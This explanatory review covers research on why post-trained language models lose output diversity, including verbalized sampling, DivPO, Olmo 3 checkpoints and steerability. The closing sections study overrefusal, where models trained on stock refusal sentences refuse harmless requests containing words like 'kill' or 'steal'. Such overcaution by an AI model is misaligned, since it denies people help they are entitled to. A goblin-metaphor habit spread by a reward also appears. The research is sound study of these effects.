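The team also tested five smaller base models on four other preference datasets. The base models rated the preferred answer as more likely in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. This test did not control for correctness. One of the datasets, UltraFeedback, contains judgements by GPT-4 instead of people, so human psychology cannot be the direct cause of the whole pattern.

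It is also hard to tell how much narrowing an α of 0.57 would cause. The regression used the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of n tokens each, the equivalent α in the formula is 0.57/n. If the coefficient is the same at every length, odds of 10 to 1 in the base model would become:

| Length of both answers | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
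|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | about 19 to 1 | about 7,000 to 1 |
| 100 tokens | about 11 to 1 | about 37 to 1 |

Under these assumptions, typicality bias could matter a great deal for one-line jokes, especially when the KL penalty is weak, but much less for long answers.

### A habit learned from a reward: OpenAI's goblins

Rewards can also make an unusual expression common. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to put goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4 and was especially common in responses to users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality. That setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, which works out to nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the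 rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers with these words higher. OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which developers reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthens any habit in those answers. The company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with unusually frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

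Typicality bias is a poor explanation for the goblin metaphors, since they are unconventional. In both cases, however, the reward consistently favours one style over others that may be just as good. OpenAI did not publish the size of the reward difference, so readers cannot tell from its account how small a preference was enough to create the habit.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress mentions of goblins.

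### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which needs no training. Instead of asking the model for one joke about coffee, the user asks for five, each with its probability. A program can then draw one joke using the probabilities as weights. In the paper's example, the probabilities are 0.15, 0.12, 0.07, 0.07 and 0.06. They add up to 0.47, so the program would have to rescale them, which gives the most likely joke a chance of about 32%. A user who wants stranger jokes can ask for ones with a probability below 0.10.

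The method works because different prompts have different most likely answers. A collapsed model gives the same joke whenever someone asks for one, but the most likely list of five jokes contains five different jokes. Zhang and colleagues also argue that a list with probabilities could reproduce the base model's whole distribution, whereas a plain list doesn't show which items are more common. Their proof shows only that this is possible, and it assumes that the trained model can state those probabilities accurately.

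They tested this by asking models to name a US state. When asked directly, Claude 4 Sonnet said California about 95% of the time. They compared its answers with how often each state's name appears in a large collection of web pages. The KL divergence from those frequencies was 16.16 for direct prompting, 0.44 for a list with equal weights and 0.12 for the probabilities from verbalized sampling. The comparison is rough because "Washington" and "New York" on a web page often mean the cities.

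For creative writing, the team collected 30 outputs per prompt and kept every candidate instead of drawing one from each list. The table gives averages across the models tested. Diversity is how much the outputs differ in meaning on average, from 0 to 100, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet graded quality.

| Task | Diversity, direct | Diversity, plain list | Diversity, verbalized | Quality, direct | Quality, verbalized |
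|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 | 61.9 | 61.0 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 | 59.3 | 56.5 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 | 84.0 | 82.8 |

Verbalized sampling produced output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct prompting did, but a plain list provided most of that gain, including almost 90% of it for jokes. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), human raters gave pairs of jokes 1.83 for direct prompting, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for verbalized sampling. Their ratings of the two kinds of list differed more for poems and stories.

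Quality fell only slightly on average, but some models lost more. Llama 3.1 70B's quality score on poems fell from 48.7 to 41.5, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's barely changed. Asking the model to reason before writing its list worked better overall, raising the diversity of poems to 25.8 and their quality to 64.7. Longer outputs cost more and take longer to produce.

Zhang and colleagues checked accuracy with 300 factual questions. The top answer was right 32.9% of the time with verbalized sampling and 31.0% with direct prompting. They also sent 353 harmful prompts to six models, which refused 97.5% of them with verbalized sampling and 98.2% with direct prompting. That difference is smaller than the variation the team reports for either method. The safety test contained no harmless prompts, so it did not measure overrefusal.

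An experiment with Tulu 3, a family of models with published versions from each training stage, shows when variety disappears. The base model's poems had a diversity score of 45.4. With direct prompting, the score fell to 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed around 30 throughout. This is evidence against the claim, examined in the next section, that nothing done at inference can recover lost variety.

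About 70% of the loss of diversity under direct prompting came before preference training, so typicality bias in the preference data cannot have caused that part. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always reduce diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that it can raise or lower diversity to bring it closer to the target, and that some models' outputs are too varied.

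### Do the probabilities matter?

In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a prompt that asks for as many valid answers as possible. They measured diversity coverage, which is the total quality score of all the distinct answers divided by the best possible total for that number of answers. Repeated answers and worthless new ones add nothing to the score.

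They tried both methods on questions with a fixed set of answers, such as naming a country in North America, and on open-ended requests, such as telling a joke. They put the instructions either in the user's message or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before it. With 50 answers per question, the coverage was:

| Model and questions | Plain list, user's message | Verbalized, user's message | Plain list, system prompt | Verbalized, system prompt |
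|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, fixed answers | 88.6% | 89.8% | 72.0% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o, fixed answers | 89.8% | 84.3% | 68.1% | 68.6% |
| Llama 8B, open-ended | 10.0% | 9.2% | 8.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4o, open-ended | 11.0% | 8.7% | 7.3% | 7.3% |

Verbalized sampling did as well as the plain list or better when the instructions were in the system prompt, where Zhang and colleagues had put theirs. But both methods did better with the instructions in the user's message, where the plain list won three of the four comparisons. Liu and colleagues concluded that verbalized sampling performs about the same as their simpler prompt or worse, and left it out of their main experiments.

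This result may not hold for stronger models. Liu and colleagues tested one small model and GPT-4o, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling increased diversity 1.5 to 2 times as much in larger models as in smaller ones. Still, in both papers, asking for several answers at once gave much more variety than asking for one answer repeatedly. The probabilities seem to add little, so a user who wants ten ideas for a layover can probably leave them out.

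Asking a model for all its answers at once can increase variety but lower quality. In a test by Liu and colleagues with 50 answers per prompt, a randomly chosen model gave an average of 13.7 distinct answers when asked for one at a time and 27.8 when asked for all of them together. Average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 on a ten-point scale. On another set of prompts, the answers were about a third as long. Answers also tended to get worse toward the end of a list.

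### Diverse Preference Optimization

A better prompt changes what the model writes only for people who use it. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) change the training instead. Their method, DivPO, uses the ordinary DPO loss but selects different pairs of answers to train on.

For each prompt, the model writes several answers and a reward model scores them. Standard DPO usually prefers the highest-scoring answer and rejects the lowest-scoring one. DivPO first uses a threshold ρ to form a pool of good answers and a pool of poor ones. If scores run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 30%, answers scoring at least 7 are good and those scoring at most 3 are poor. DivPO then prefers the rarest good answer and rejects the most common poor one.

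Suppose three of the good answers to the airport prompt suggest reading and one suggests sketching the other passengers. DivPO chooses the sketching answer as the preferred one, even if a reading answer scored higher. The rejected answer might be the empty remark that airports offer many activities, if the model often gives it. DivPO can measure rarity by an answer's probability under the model, by how uncommon its words are, or by another language model's rating. The method thus works against typicality bias by favouring unfamiliar answers among those that pass the quality threshold.

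In one experiment, Lanchantin and colleagues asked for a random person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Llama 3.1 8B named the person Astrid more than 10% of the time. The team generated 10,000 people with each model and counted the distinct values as a share of the valid outputs. The DPO and DivPO models here trained online, meaning on fresh answers throughout training:

| Model | First names | Cities | Occupations | Quality score |
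|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.5% | 13.8% | 27.9% | 0.141 |
| GPT-4o | 2.6% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.140 |
| DPO | 11.6% | 3.2% | 10.8% | 0.139 |
| DivPO | 52.0% | 45.4% | 65.0% | 0.141 |

On average, DivPO scored 54.1% for diversity and DPO 8.5%. DivPO's score is more than six times as high, and the "45.6% more diversity" in the paper's abstract is the difference in percentage points. The test conditions were favourable, however, because the team trained and evaluated the models on the same single prompt, and every valid output had the same reward, so DivPO did not have to trade quality for rarity.

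The online version of DivPO beat a version trained on a fixed set of pairs by about nine percentage points. Online training recalculates which answers are rare as the model changes, so an answer that becomes common loses its advantage. A reward that favours a particular unusual word, as with the goblins, keeps favouring it even after it becomes common.

The next task was to list five words for a story with a given title, using 5,000 titles for training and 1,000 others for testing. With ρ at 30%, DivPO used 74.6% more distinct words than DPO, while its quality score was 6.4% lower. Compared with the original Llama model, it was 13.6% more diverse and scored 39.6% higher on quality. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained only 31 different words, and "witness" appeared 11 times. DivPO's lists contained 58, with the same average quality score.

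The gain was much smaller in full stories. The team gave each model's word lists to the original Llama model, which wrote a paragraph from each list. Stories from DivPO's lists had 15% more distinct words than those from DPO's but scored about 2% lower on quality. Raising ρ to 50% increased the variety further but lowered the quality score to about 7% below DPO's. The variety measures count words, so they don't show how much the plots differed.

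The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) places verbalized sampling at the stage where developers generate candidate answers and DivPO at the stage where they select from them. The two could therefore work together, because DivPO can only choose a rare answer if the model has written one.

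## Where Olmo 3 loses variety during post-training

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after initially training it on raw text, including supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Researchers have long disagreed about which of these stages reduces the variety of a model's outputs.

In 2023, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues reported in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the form of preference training that uses a reward model, made output significantly less varied than supervised fine-tuning alone did. They saw this effect in summaries but found no meaningful difference on instruction following, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes.

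A dispute on the forum LessWrong, around the release of GPT-4, pointed to fine-tuning instead. An earlier post had linked RLHF to the behaviour of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which tended to answer 97 when asked for a random number between 0 and 100. OpenAI later disclosed that it had trained this model by supervised fine-tuning on highly rated answers. Conjecture's *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* then reported that text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, did not favour 97 in this way. One commenter replied that the newer model's poems were still all alike. Conjecture had measured how unpredictable the next token was, but a model can vary its wording at every step and still end every story with a wedding party. The commenter suggested comparing embeddings of whole answers.

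### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used embeddings in this way to study Olmo 3, an open family of models whose developers released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after each stage. The team compared 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each: one base model and the 12 models its developers made from it by three routes.

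Think is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Its developers fine-tuned it on about 2.3 million examples of reasoning written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, then applied DPO, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Instruct, which answers directly, went through the same three stages, but its 2.2 million fine-tuning examples came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. For RL-Zero, the developers skipped fine-tuning and DPO and used reinforcement learning to train six versions with different rewards.

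Karouzos and colleagues tested the models on 15 tasks, including summarisation, mathematics, programming, story writing and questions about contested values. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and removed Think's reasoning, so that only its final answers counted. Semantic diversity was the average distance between the embeddings of answers to the same prompt. The table gives the change at each stage in percentage points, with the base model's diversity as 100%:

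| Route | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety came before preference training. Tulu 3's poems, described in the previous section, also lost most of their variety at fine-tuning. Instruct lost a further 23 points at DPO.

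Some tasks differed greatly from these averages. On GSM8K's maths problems, DPO raised Instruct's diversity by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37.

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity, but training also changed them much less than it changed Think. The base model solved 56% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, the RL-Zero models between 50% and 61%, and Think 93%. The RL-Zero models' stories were also about as good as the base model's. The type of reward seemed to matter, since a model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity and one rewarded for working code kept 88%. However, more than 60% of that gap comes from a single programming task, on which the instruction-following model's answers were twice as varied as the base model's.

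### Why training data is the main suspect

Think and Instruct went through the same kinds of training, so the method alone cannot explain why they lost variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues suspect the fine-tuning data. Answers from two similar models cover only a small part of the possible range, and a model that learns to imitate them well will be about as narrow.

This could also explain why DPO reduced variety less in Think than in Instruct. Think's range of answers had already narrowed, so the preferred and rejected answers in its training pairs were probably both close to what it already wrote, and DPO had little to change. Instruct still had a wider range, and DPO made its less common answers rarer.

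The comparison is complicated because Instruct's developers started its fine-tuning from Think's fine-tuned checkpoint, not from the base model. Fine-tuning from there raised Instruct's diversity from 38% to 62% of the base model's level. This supports the team's suspicion, because the broader data seems to have restored some of the variety lost in Think's fine-tuning. But retraining a model that has already lost variety may work differently from training the base model. The datasets also differ in more than their number of sources, since Instruct's examples leave out the reasoning and include calls to software tools. The paper's text describes Think's larger loss at fine-tuning as uniform across all 15 tasks, but according to its appendix, Instruct lost more on two of them.

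Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, provide more direct evidence. They fine-tuned models on sets of short stories that covered 5, 14 or 48 topics. Every set had the same number of stories, about 200,000, so only their variety changed. Models trained on more topics wrote about a wider range of topics. The team found the same pattern when it varied the number of personas in the stories.

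However, broader data may only delay the loss of variety. Think and Instruct finished only four points apart. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determines when and how sharply a model narrows, but not how narrow it ends up. They think preserving more variety at the end would probably require a different training objective.

### More varied wording, fewer meanings

Post-training often made the wording of answers more varied while making their meanings more alike. On story writing, a lexical score based on the number of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while the semantic score fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Across all tasks, the average Vendi score, which estimates how many of 16 answers are effectively different, fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8.

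Karouzos and colleagues interpret this as the model expressing the same content in different words. A model that has learned to recommend reading at the airport can still phrase that advice in many ways, and raters may have no reason to prefer one phrasing over another.

Repetition within answers may also play a part. Base models often get stuck repeating the same few sentences, as Conjecture saw in older models. These loops lower the lexical score even when the 16 answers are about different things. If training removes them, the score rises without the answers becoming any less alike. On GSM8K, however, the lexical score fell from 0.45 to 0.32 for Think.

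On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested values, Think's semantic diversity fell by 78%. But its answers still contradicted each other slightly more often than they agreed, according to a model that judges whether one text implies or contradicts another. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the contradictions reflected several points of view or just inconsistency.

### Can a change at inference restore variety?

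Reasoning before answering might make Think's answers more uniform. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section, which made the model answer directly. They report that this did not restore variety on any task, and conclude that the collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone".

The detailed results are less clear-cut. On summaries of Reddit posts, turning off reasoning doubled Think's semantic diversity from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. Diversity also rose substantially on two sets of news articles. But the summaries became much worse. A judge model rated the Reddit summaries above the reference summaries 12.5% of the time, down from 38.2%. On most other tasks, diversity hardly changed, and accuracy on mathematics, programming and instruction following fell by 8 to 32 points.

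Turning off reasoning is therefore a poor remedy, but other changes are possible at inference. Verbalized sampling recovered much of the variety that Tulu 3's poems had lost. Springer and colleagues also got more varied stories by asking a model for several at once, though these were still less varied than the base model's.

### Removing errors or losing good answers?

A model's outputs become less varied when it stops giving wrong answers, and some researchers argue that this explains most of the narrowing after post-training.

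Karouzos and colleagues tested the idea on six tasks with answers that a program can check. They measured semantic diversity among all 16 answers to a prompt, then among only the correct ones. The share of the loss that is genuine narrowing is

fall in diversity among correct answers / fall in diversity among all answers

On MBPP, a set of programming problems, diversity among all answers fell from 0.291 for the base model to 0.089 for Think. Among correct answers, it fell from 0.196 to 0.064. The drop among correct answers was 65% as large as the drop among all answers, so about two-thirds of the lost diversity came from a narrower range of correct answers and the rest from removing errors.

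The paper's text gives 38% for MBPP, which is also 100% minus Instruct's 62%, so the text may have swapped the two shares. The table compares the percentages in the text with those calculated from the diversity scores in the appendix. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as a word limit, and HumanEval is another set of programming problems.

| Task | Genuine narrowing, paper's text | Think, from the scores | Instruct, from the scores |
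|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 83% | 95% | 91% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% | 70–71% | 60–70% |
| MBPP | 38% | 65% | 62% |
| HumanEval | under 10% | not calculated | 10% |

On either set of figures, quality control explains most of the loss of variety on HumanEval and very little of it on IFEval. The models are not compared on quite the same problems, because a problem counts only if the model gives at least two correct answers to it. The base model's figures leave out many of the harder problems that only the trained models could solve.

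Genuine narrowing may make repeated attempts less useful. In majority voting, a program samples several answers and takes the most common one. On a set of algebra problems, Think without its reasoning and the RL-Zero model trained on math each solved about 49% on the first attempt. RL-Zero's correct solutions were about twice as varied, and voting over 16 answers raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think. The link between varied correct solutions and the larger gain is probably indirect, because all correct solutions to a problem count as the same vote, whatever their method. RL-Zero may have gained more because its mistakes were also more varied.

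Stories are harder to judge because there are no wrong answers to remove. A judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, preferred the final Think and Instruct stories to the base model's 97.3% of the time, but the effective number of distinct stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to 2.6. The judge compared stories in pairs, so its preferences could reflect better writing but not repetition across a model's 16 stories.

Most of the improvement in quality came by the end of fine-tuning, when Instruct's stories already beat the base model's 93.1% of the time. The later stages raised Instruct's win rate by 4.2 points and removed 27% of its remaining semantic diversity. They raised Think's win rate by half a point and removed 17% of its remaining diversity. A win rate this close to 100% may understate further improvement, but these figures give little reason to think that all of the narrowing was necessary for quality.

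### Model size and sampling settings

All of these models have 7 billion parameters and belong to one family, and the gap that Karouzos and colleagues found might be wider in larger models. Springer and colleagues compared stories beginning "Once upon a time" from base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion). Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger instruction-tuned models wrote less varied ones when asked for one story at a time.

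Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0. The lower temperature reduced the base model's semantic diversity by 11%, much less than the 62% that Think lost during fine-tuning. They did not test whether a higher temperature would help the trained models.

### Fine-tuning on human answers

If fine-tuning mainly passes on the variety of its data, it should also be able to add variety to a model that has too little. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, from September 2026, tests this by measuring how often two answers to the same prompt match, then dividing the rate for a model by the rate for people. A ratio above 1 means the model has too little variety, and below 1 means it has too much, which the paper calls over-dispersion.

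Suppose travellers are evenly split between reading and napping. Two randomly chosen travellers then give the same answer half the time. If 90% of a model's answers are "read" and the rest are "nap", two randomly chosen answers match 82% of the time, so the model's ratio is 0.82 / 0.5 = 1.64.

The team fine-tuned four small models from the Gemma and Qwen families on people's answers to three large surveys. Three of the four started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and all four ended close to 1. The team then fine-tuned models on human solutions to programming problems and scored pairs of programs by how similar their structure was. The ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64, and fine-tuning moved them toward 1 from both above and below.

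The paper also proves that the two match rates differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If that divergence is 0.01, the rates can differ by at most 0.1. Match rates always lie between 0 and 1, so the bound rules nothing out once the divergence reaches 1, which can easily happen with long answers.

These results are compatible with Think's large loss of variety. A model can learn how much people vary when it is fine-tuned on many people's answers, but it learns a narrower range from the output of two models.

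### Preserving variety with annotations

Developers often want the style and helpfulness of their fine-tuning examples without the narrow choice of content. Springer and colleagues separate the two by having the model write a short plan before each answer. The probability of an answer y to a prompt x is then a sum over all possible plans z:

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

The first factor is what the model writes about, and the second is how it writes about it. Ordinary fine-tuning changes both, but Springer and colleagues try to change only the second.

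The method starts before post-training, when another model labels passages of the pretraining text with tags for features such as topic, location and the people mentioned. The model being trained learns to predict these tags along with the text. During fine-tuning, it is given a prompt, the tags for the answer and the answer, but the training loss almost always leaves out the tags. Fine-tuning therefore teaches the model to write an answer that fits the tags, with little direct effect on which tags it generates. When someone later asks for a story, the model first writes its own tags, perhaps giving Baghdad as the location, and then writes a story to match.

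The team trained models with up to 2.5 billion parameters and measured variety by the entropy of features such as a story's location, genre and main character. At the largest size, the base model scored 8.56, and ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 6.88. The annotated model scored 8.30, so annotation prevented about 85% of the loss. The two methods had almost the same average accuracy on nine reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, at 62.3% and 62.4%.

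Both parts of the method were necessary. When the annotated model skipped the tags and answered directly, its score fell to 7.01. Adding tags only at fine-tuning, after ordinary pretraining, also gave much less variety, so a developer could not get the same variety by fine-tuning an existing model with tags. The models were small, and some of their stories were odd, such as one in which "the cities grew strange, and humans became less relatable to one another". The team stopped at supervised fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the variety would survive DPO or RLHF.

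### Losing the ability to take another perspective

A narrow default is less of a problem if a model can still give other answers on request. An assistant that usually suggests recipes with meat can still help a vegan if it switches when asked. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) therefore distinguishes default collapse from loss of steerability. Default collapse means that a model's answers to neutral prompts concentrate on one perspective, while loss of steerability means that the model becomes worse at adopting another perspective when told to.

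They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers from opposite ends of a cultural dimension, such as individualism and collectivism. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to choose the same side every time. Early in training, the models began choosing that side on almost all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at following explicit instructions to answer from the other side, even on topics the training had not covered.

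The team also found both effects with DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama 3.1. A weaker KL penalty made models harder to steer. Steerability declined later when models answered in their own words, and some models that no longer picked the other side's option could still argue for it.

In most failures, the models seemed unable to follow the steering instructions rather than unwilling. They were increasingly unable to tell which of two answers expressed a given perspective. The team then gave the final Llama 3.1 models a little extra training on such questions. Recognition accuracy and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90%, and the models largely kept their trained default. The recognition questions resemble the steering instructions, so part of the recovery may be transfer between similar tasks.

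Real post-training combines many values and uses much less consistent labels, so these experiments do not show how steerable deployed models are. They do suggest that remedies that rely on prompting may fail, because a prompt cannot bring out a perspective that the model no longer recognises.

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to counter default collapse during training. The developer sets a target for how often each perspective should appear and penalises the model for departing from it. In their analysis, the best share for each perspective is proportional to

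p^(1−α) · q^α

where p is its share under ordinary preference training, q is its target share, and α, between 0 and 1, reflects the strength of the penalty. Suppose ordinary training would give one perspective 98% of the answers and the target is an even split. With α at 0.5, the odds fall from 49 to 1 to 7 to 1, and the minority perspective appears in 12.5% of answers instead of 2%. The relative probabilities of answers within each perspective stay the same.

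In two preliminary tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, a practical version of the method moved answers on one cultural dimension closer to the target mix while a reward pushed answers on another dimension toward one side. The developer still has to choose the target, and the team has not yet tested whether the method preserves steerability.

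## How stock refusal sentences teach models to react to trigger words

Fine-tuning data also affects which harmless requests a model refuses. Developers often teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests paired with answers that begin "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and then explain why. Because the apology is much the same for every request, the model can learn to produce it whenever a request contains a word like "kill", without learning what makes a request harmful.

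### Separating the refusal sentence from the rationale

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) tested this idea by splitting each training answer into a refusal sentence, which declines the request, and a rationale, which explains why. In the public safety dataset they used, 1,922 of 2,163 answers begin with a refusal sentence followed by a rationale.

They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions with helpful answers and 256 harmful requests. Another model rewrote the answers to the harmful requests to create three versions of the training data, one with a refusal sentence and a rationale, one with only the refusal sentence, and one with only the rationale. The rest of the training was identical. All training was supervised fine-tuning, so the results may not carry over to preference training.

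A model trained only on rationales can still decline harmful requests. When asked how to blow up a house, the Llama version replied that this was illegal and dangerous and gave no instructions, but it did give the steps for blowing up a balloon. The version trained on both parts apologised each time and advised caution when handling balloons.

The table shows the share of harmless prompts that each model answered, across XSTest and OKTest, a similar benchmark:

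| Model | Both parts | Refusal sentence only | Rationale only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40% | 46% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 55% | 76% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48% | 54% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% | 42% | 71% |

Kim and Kim found the same advantage for rationales in models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. When they cut each rationale to its first sentence, about the length of a refusal sentence, the four models still answered 66% to 74% of the harmless prompts, so length does not explain the advantage. More safety data didn't help the models trained on refusal sentences. With 2,048 harmful requests instead of 256, the Llama model trained only on refusal sentences answered 18% of the harmless prompts, while the rationale-only model answered 66%.

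Models also answered fewer of the harmless prompts when the refusal sentence came at the start of the training answers (40% to 52%) than when it came at the end (55% to 63%). Models trained on rationales that named the request ("Counterfeiting money is illegal") answered 73% to 84% of the harmless prompts, compared with 58% to 75% for models trained on generic rationales ("Engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal").

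The grading may exaggerate these differences. The judge model counted any answer containing a disclaimer or ethical caution as a refusal, even if the requested information followed. For example, it counted an answer as a refusal because the model apologised for having no body to shoot a football goal with, even though it then gave tips on shooting. Models trained to apologise are especially likely to be marked as refusing in this way, so part of the gap may reflect needless apologies rather than missing help.

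### What the models lost in safety

Removing the refusal sentence made two of the four models somewhat less safe. On MaliciousInstruct, a set of openly harmful requests, Llama's compliance rate rose from 2% to 6% and Mistral's from 0% to 6%. Gemma's stayed at 3%, and Qwen's rose from 2% to 3%. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, the changes ranged from a fall of one percentage point to a rise of three.

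Training on rationales alone sometimes led to a larger increase in compliance with harmful requests. With 512 harmful requests in training, the rationale-only versions of Mistral and Gemma complied with 12% and 11% of MaliciousInstruct prompts, compared with 3% and 6% for the versions trained on both parts. With 2,048, the rate fell to 4% for both rationale-only models.

Part of the loss may come from the choice of judge. When GPT-5.1 graded the main experiment, the rationale-only models and those trained on both parts differed by at most three points on either set, and neither group was consistently safer. On four benchmarks that include adversarial prompts, the rationale-only models complied 13% to 20% of the time, about one point less than the models trained on both parts. Dropping the refusal sentence therefore did little extra harm, but these rates are still too high to conclude that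 the models were safe.

Kim and Kim call the effect on general abilities negligible, and on average it was small. But the rationale-only version of Qwen solved 69% of GSM8K's maths problems, compared with 76% for the version trained on both parts.

Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B answered 83% of the harmless prompts and complied with 4% to 7% of the harmful ones. This is a better balance than the rationale-only Llama's, so removing refusal sentences is not the only way to reduce overrefusal. Meta has not published its training data, so it is hard to tell what produced the difference.

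### How the opening becomes tied to a word

The most direct evidence that models link refusal sentences to particular words comes from an experiment with the words "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". Kim and Kim started with the rationale-only data and added a refusal sentence to only about 51 of the 256 answers, those for requests containing one chosen word. They repeated this for each word and each model, then tested the models on 50 harmless prompts per word.

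In all 20 cases, the model answered fewer harmless prompts containing the chosen word, with an average drop of about 17 percentage points. For instance, adding the sentence to requests about stealing reduced the share of harmless "steal" prompts that Mistral answered from 68% to 40%. The average drop for the other four words was about 6 points, so most, but not all, of the effect was specific to the chosen word. Most versions answered fewer harmless prompts about money, whichever word the team had chosen.

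A stock opening can increase overrefusal even if it isn't a refusal. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale in the safety data, the Llama model answered 45% of the harmless prompts, compared with 40% when a stock refusal came before the rationales and 65% with rationales alone. When asked how to fix a cracked pipe, it thanked the user, warned that pipes could be dangerous and recommended a plumber. A fixed phrase that appears mainly with harmful requests seems to signal what kind of answer should follow.

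If repeated refusal sentences cause overrefusal, varying them should reduce it. When Kim and Kim replaced the refusal sentences with 15 different ones, the share of harmless prompts answered rose to 55% for Llama and 63% for Mistral but stayed at 48% for Gemma. Mistral's compliance with the harmful prompts in AdvBench also rose, from 1% to 10%.

They also looked for the words that most affected how a model began its answer, by blanking out one prompt token at a time and measuring the change in the entropy of the first output token. In the Llama model trained on both parts, the team classed the influential tokens as risky words in 61% of the 79 XSTest prompts it inspected, and as meaningful content in only 9%. In the rationale-only model, the figure for meaningful content was 99%. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with the five words, because people had to categorize each token.

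### Refusal triggers and how far they reach

Training a model to refuse a harmful request can also teach it to associate the request's harmless parts with refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, by Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), calls such parts refusal triggers. In the paper's example, a model trained to refuse "Can you help me create a fake testimonial video?" may come to associate refusal with asking for help and with creating a video, though both are harmless.

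To extract the triggers, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request to remove the harm and keep the rest. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open the cabinet legally and retrieve the documents. They kept a rewritten request only if GPT-4o answered it.

GPT-4o then produced three more versions, each further from the original. The closest is a paraphrase with the same people, objects and actions. The next may drop one element, such as the word "legally". The most distant may drop any number of elements, which can leave only a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

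The team fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that others had already altered to refuse very little. The table shows how often it refused these harmless requests. In the last column, harmful requests had 20% of the weight in training and harmless ones had 80%:

| Harmless request | Before training | Trained on harmful requests only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal trigger | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
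| Paraphrase | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| May drop one element | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| May drop several elements | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

Paraphrasing made almost no difference, so the model was not just reacting to exact words. Refusals fell noticeably only when the content changed. But the most distant requests are also vaguer and may sound less suspicious. In a separate experiment, even before the new training, Llama 2 refused 22% of the triggers but only 3% of the most distant versions.

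Xue and colleagues also compared the model's internal representations of ordinary chat requests with those of the triggers. Requests that Llama 2 refused after training were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that the similarity caused the refusals.

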